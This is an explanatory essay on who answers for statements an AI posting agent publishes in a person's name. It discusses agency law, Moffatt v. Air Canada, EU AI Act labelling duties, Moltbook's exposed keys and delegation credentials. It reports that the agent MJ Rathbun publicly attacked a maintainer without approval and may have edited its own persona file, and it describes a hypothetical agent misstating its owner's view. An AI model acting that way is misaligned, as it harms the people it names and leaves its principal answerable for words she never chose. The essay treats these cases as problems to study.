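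Approval should work whether an error comes from a missing document or from the model's own opinions, provided that Okafor reads the draft. She is more likely to catch a reversed position than a slightly softened one. If only she can say what she thinks, her approval is also the only one of these measures that could clear a post about the exemption. She might read the draft and decide after some thought that she agrees, which would make the post accurate by the time it is published. She might also approve it without considering whether she agrees, because it sounds like her and she is in a hurry.

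## Who answers for a statement the person never made?

Suppose the rent cap post gets past every check. A council officer quotes it in a briefing, and a property company that supports the charity cancels a donation. Okafor replies that she has never wanted a cap. People may believe her and still ask who is responsible for the post. It could be Okafor, because the post carries her name, or the operator, if someone else runs the agent, or possibly nobody.

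### What readers had reason to believe

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has long dealt with representatives who exceed their instructions. Suppose the charity's office manager orders £3,000 worth of boilers from a regular supplier, although Okafor has privately told him to spend no more than £500. The charity must normally pay, because Okafor had let the manager place similar orders for years, which led the supplier to reasonably believe that he could place this one. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If a stranger had rung the supplier and pretended to work for the charity, the charity would owe nothing, because Okafor had done nothing to make the supplier believe him.

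Okafor gave the agent her account and let it post for months, so readers have good reason to think she stands behind its posts. If the agent posted an offer that the charity would pay the first month's rent for any family that moved this week, a family that signed a lease because of the offer might be able to hold the charity to it.

Apparent authority applies less easily to opinions. It affects a principal's legal relations with other people, and a post such as "Cap the rents this year" makes no promise for a court to enforce. It matters more when a post harms someone, for example by falsely calling a named landlord a thief. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a principal can be liable for defamation by a representative who appeared to have authority to speak.

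The *Restatement* also counts only persons as agents, and treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. That may make it harder for Okafor to disown the post. If an employee had written it against her instructions, she could argue that the employee exceeded their authority. But a program has no authority to exceed, so the post looks more like her own careless statement.

If an admirer ran an agent in Okafor's name without telling her, the admirer would be responsible, since she had done nothing to suggest that it spoke for her. Her position would weaken if she learned that people were relying on the account and she didn't warn them.

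### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 in total and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

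Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It also held that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

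The Moffatt decision rests on negligent misrepresentation, not on apparent authority. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Few of Okafor's readers could show all this. She probably doesn't owe a duty of care to everyone who follows her, and the property company saved money rather than losing it when it cancelled its donation. Okafor herself loses the most, but she would be the defendant in such a claim. If a consultant ran the agent for her, she might have a claim against the consultant, depending on their contract.

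Five days after the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) sent other lawyers a message of the same title, calling the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on a contract term without producing the contract and never explaining why a company shouldn't answer for its own chatbot.

Two courts ruled differently in 2025 on false claims made by AI systems. A Hamburg court barred xAI from repeating a false claim that Grok had posted on X about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it had appeared on the company's account for Grok. In Georgia, a court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, and OpenAI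 had warned users about errors. Okafor's situation is closer to xAI's, since her agent posts publicly, without a warning, to people who believe it. But both cases concerned false claims about somebody else, and neither settles whether a person is bound by an opinion that an agent posts in their name.

### What European law requires

The European Union has approached the problem by requiring disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act gives some duties to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others to deployers, who use them. Three of these duties are relevant to posting agents.

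| Duty | Who has it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The later date for older systems comes from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

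If Okafor's charity were in the EU, the labelling duty would probably cover the rent cap post. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define published text as text open to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers. Informing the public includes communicating opinions, and matters of public interest include local politics. Short texts are exempt only if they communicate no real knowledge, opinions or facts. If Okafor posts as the charity's director, the charity would be the deployer, not Okafor personally. A tenant who runs an agent purely as a private hobby has no labelling duty, even if the agent posts about the same rent cap.

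The charity could leave out the label if a human had reviewed the post and someone held editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a reviewer with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or automated review doesn't count, so a post checked only by software would still need the label. If the AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer signs off, the exception no longer applies. The public should also be able to find out easily who is responsible. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

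None of this ensures that the post matches Okafor's opinion. A press officer could confirm that 4,100 families are on the waiting list, approve the sentence about capping rents, and satisfy the exception without knowing her view. A label wouldn't help either, because "written by AI" would be true whether the post supported the cap or opposed it.

The guidelines come closer to addressing attribution when an agent talks to people directly, as Okafor's does in its replies. The agent should then disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. This helps a reader who wants to complain. But the label "AI assistant acting for Ruth Okafor" also indicates that she authorised the agent, which could strengthen a claim of apparent authority if she had approved the wording.

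Fines for hiding the AI's role can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small organisation. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

### The operator of MJ Rathbun

Readers of Okafor's posts at least know whom to ask about them. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, did not know whom to ask when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him in February 2026. The agent's operator contacted him six days later, but anonymously.

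Shambaugh published the operator's account on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. The operator had it schedule most of its own tasks. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent later reported that people were angry, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

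Even if all of this is true, it is a weak excuse, because the operator had given the agent standing permission to answer anyone in public and had discouraged it from asking first. Okafor gave her agent much the same permission, though she was the main victim herself.

Shambaugh couldn't verify the account. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The activity log on The Shamblog shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack came about eight hours in. The log is good evidence that software was running, but it reveals little about what the operator had typed, since the operator could have messaged the agent at any point.

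It is also unclear who wrote the persona file. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several of them and the agent added others. If so, nobody had read and approved all the instructions the agent was following. That doesn't excuse the operator, who could have opened the file at any time.

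The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh took this as a sign that nobody was supervising the agent. He asked its operator to shut it down, and its account on GitHub, where it had been submitting code, became inactive.

Ars Technica then covered the story in an article that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh, a clearer case of false attribution than the attack had been. Its senior AI reporter had used AI while preparing the article. The publication retracted the article and admitted the cause, and the reporter apologised.

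Shambaugh saw this as an example of accountability working. He knew whom to complain to, and Ars Technica had a reputation to protect. He also knew at once that the quotations were false, because they were attributed to him. With the agent, he could publish a rebuttal, but he had no editor to approach and no named person to hold responsible. He has since called for rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator.

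### Proving who wrote a post

Tracing an agent to its operator does not show who wrote a particular post. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from those that humans had prompted, using only posting times.

OpenClaw agents on Moltbook were supposed to wake at regular intervals, whereas people give instructions at irregular times. Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give a result of about 0.1. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours also average 4 hours but give a result above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

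| Version of the study | Minimum posts | Autonomous | Unclear | Human-influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2026 | 3 | 26.5% | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| 12 February 2026 | 5 | 15.3% | 29.9% | 54.8% |

The later version used more data and excluded comments from the timing analysis, and the share of human-influenced agents rose by half. It covers only the 18% of agents with enough posts. Timing also can't show what a human did. If an agent posts irregularly, its owner may have dictated every word or only told it to look at the site. An owner could also make an agent appear to run on a timer by prompting it every four hours.

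Li had no posts of known origin, so the classification had to be tested in other ways. In the earlier version, Li found that irregular agents were somewhat more likely to belong to X accounts with no followers and to post promotional material. In the later version, Li found no significant link with either the owners' accounts or the content. The main remaining test was a shutdown of the site. When Moltbook reopened, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours were irregular. But Li also writes that timer-driven agents resumed before human operators did. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The method may be useful for spotting patterns across thousands of agents, but it is much too uncertain to settle who wrote one post.

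A stranger could also have written the post. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet, including the keys that agents used to log in. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Wiz also changed the text of a live post to show that anyone could. 404 Media reported the same flaw. Moltbook finished closing the gaps on 1 February 2026, four days after opening.

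For posts from those days, the agent's name proves very little. An owner might be blamed for a stranger's words, or might deny a post that the agent did write by saying a stranger wrote it. If Okafor had to show that her agent wrote the rent cap post without her, a saved log of the run would help more than the timing, especially if it included the text the model received. But the log would be on her own computer, so a sceptic could say she had edited it.

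### A signed permission

Cryptographic signatures could settle part of this question in advance. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Okafor and her agent would each have a digital credential to identify them. She would then sign a third credential that names the agent and sets out what it may do and for how long. A website could check her signature before accepting a post, and she could withdraw the permission later.

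Such a credential would have helped Shambaugh if GitHub had required it, because someone would have had to sign for MJ Rathbun. It would also make it harder for an admirer to run an unauthorised Okafor account. It wouldn't stop someone who stole the agent's credential, at least until Okafor noticed and cancelled it.

The signature would prove that Okafor had authorised the agent, but not that it had stated her opinion correctly, so the rent cap post would pass the check. The post might even be harder to disown, because she would have signed a document allowing the agent to post about housing. Narrower permission, for example to publish only dated quotations, would protect her better, but the website would need a way to check that the agent kept to it. If she signed each post instead, her signature would apply to the specific wording, but she would have to read every post before it went out.

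### Comments filed in residents' names

When officials count opinions, a falsely attributed one can affect people who never see it. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, narrowly rejected rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through an advocacy platform that uses AI, and that some people staff contacted said they had never written one.

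If those people were right, the comments were unsupported attributions, and any sent in the name of a resident who favoured the rules also misstated that resident's views. The few denials don't show how many comments were false. Many residents may have agreed to send one and let software write it, as people have long done with form letters. It is also unclear whether the comments changed any votes, since the gas industry and many homeowners had real objections.

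Responsibility is easier to assign here than in Okafor's case. A resident who never agreed to anything has given nobody real or apparent authority, so whoever submitted the comment should answer for it. But the false comment is harder to discover, because a resident has no reason to check whether a regulator has a letter from them, whereas Okafor's followers may write to her when a post seems odd. An agency could email every commenter and count only those who confirm, but it would lose some genuine comments from people who don't answer.

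### Platform rules and corrections

Websites could do some of this checking, but European law requires little of them for text. The European Commission doesn't treat a platform that only carries someone else's AI-written post as a deployer. It just encourages platforms to keep the labels that deployers add. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists marking deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against serious risks, but that provision covers images, audio and video, so it doesn't apply to an opinion misstated in plain text. X lets the owner of an automated account add a label naming the person who runs it, so readers at least know whom to ask.

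So the correction is mostly up to Okafor. She can delete the rent cap post, but that won't remove screenshots, the council officer's briefing or an article that quotes it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 followers saw the original and another 20,000 people saw copies. If her correction reaches 3,000 of the followers and 2,000 of the others, only 5,000 of the 25,000 will have seen it. People who saw only a copy are generally the hardest to reach because they don't follow her.

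Silently deleting the post would not correct the people who remember it. It would be better for her to post from the same account that she opposes the cap, briefly explain why, and link to the original if it is still up. She should also write directly to the council officer and to any journalist who quoted her. Ars Technica could do something similar for Shambaugh fairly easily because it controlled the page where the invented quotations appeared.

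Okafor also needs to remove the post from the agent's own files, or mark it there as false, so the agent doesn't later mistake it for her view. She should add her correction to the record with a date. Other people's agents may have read the post too, and she can't know which ones kept it.
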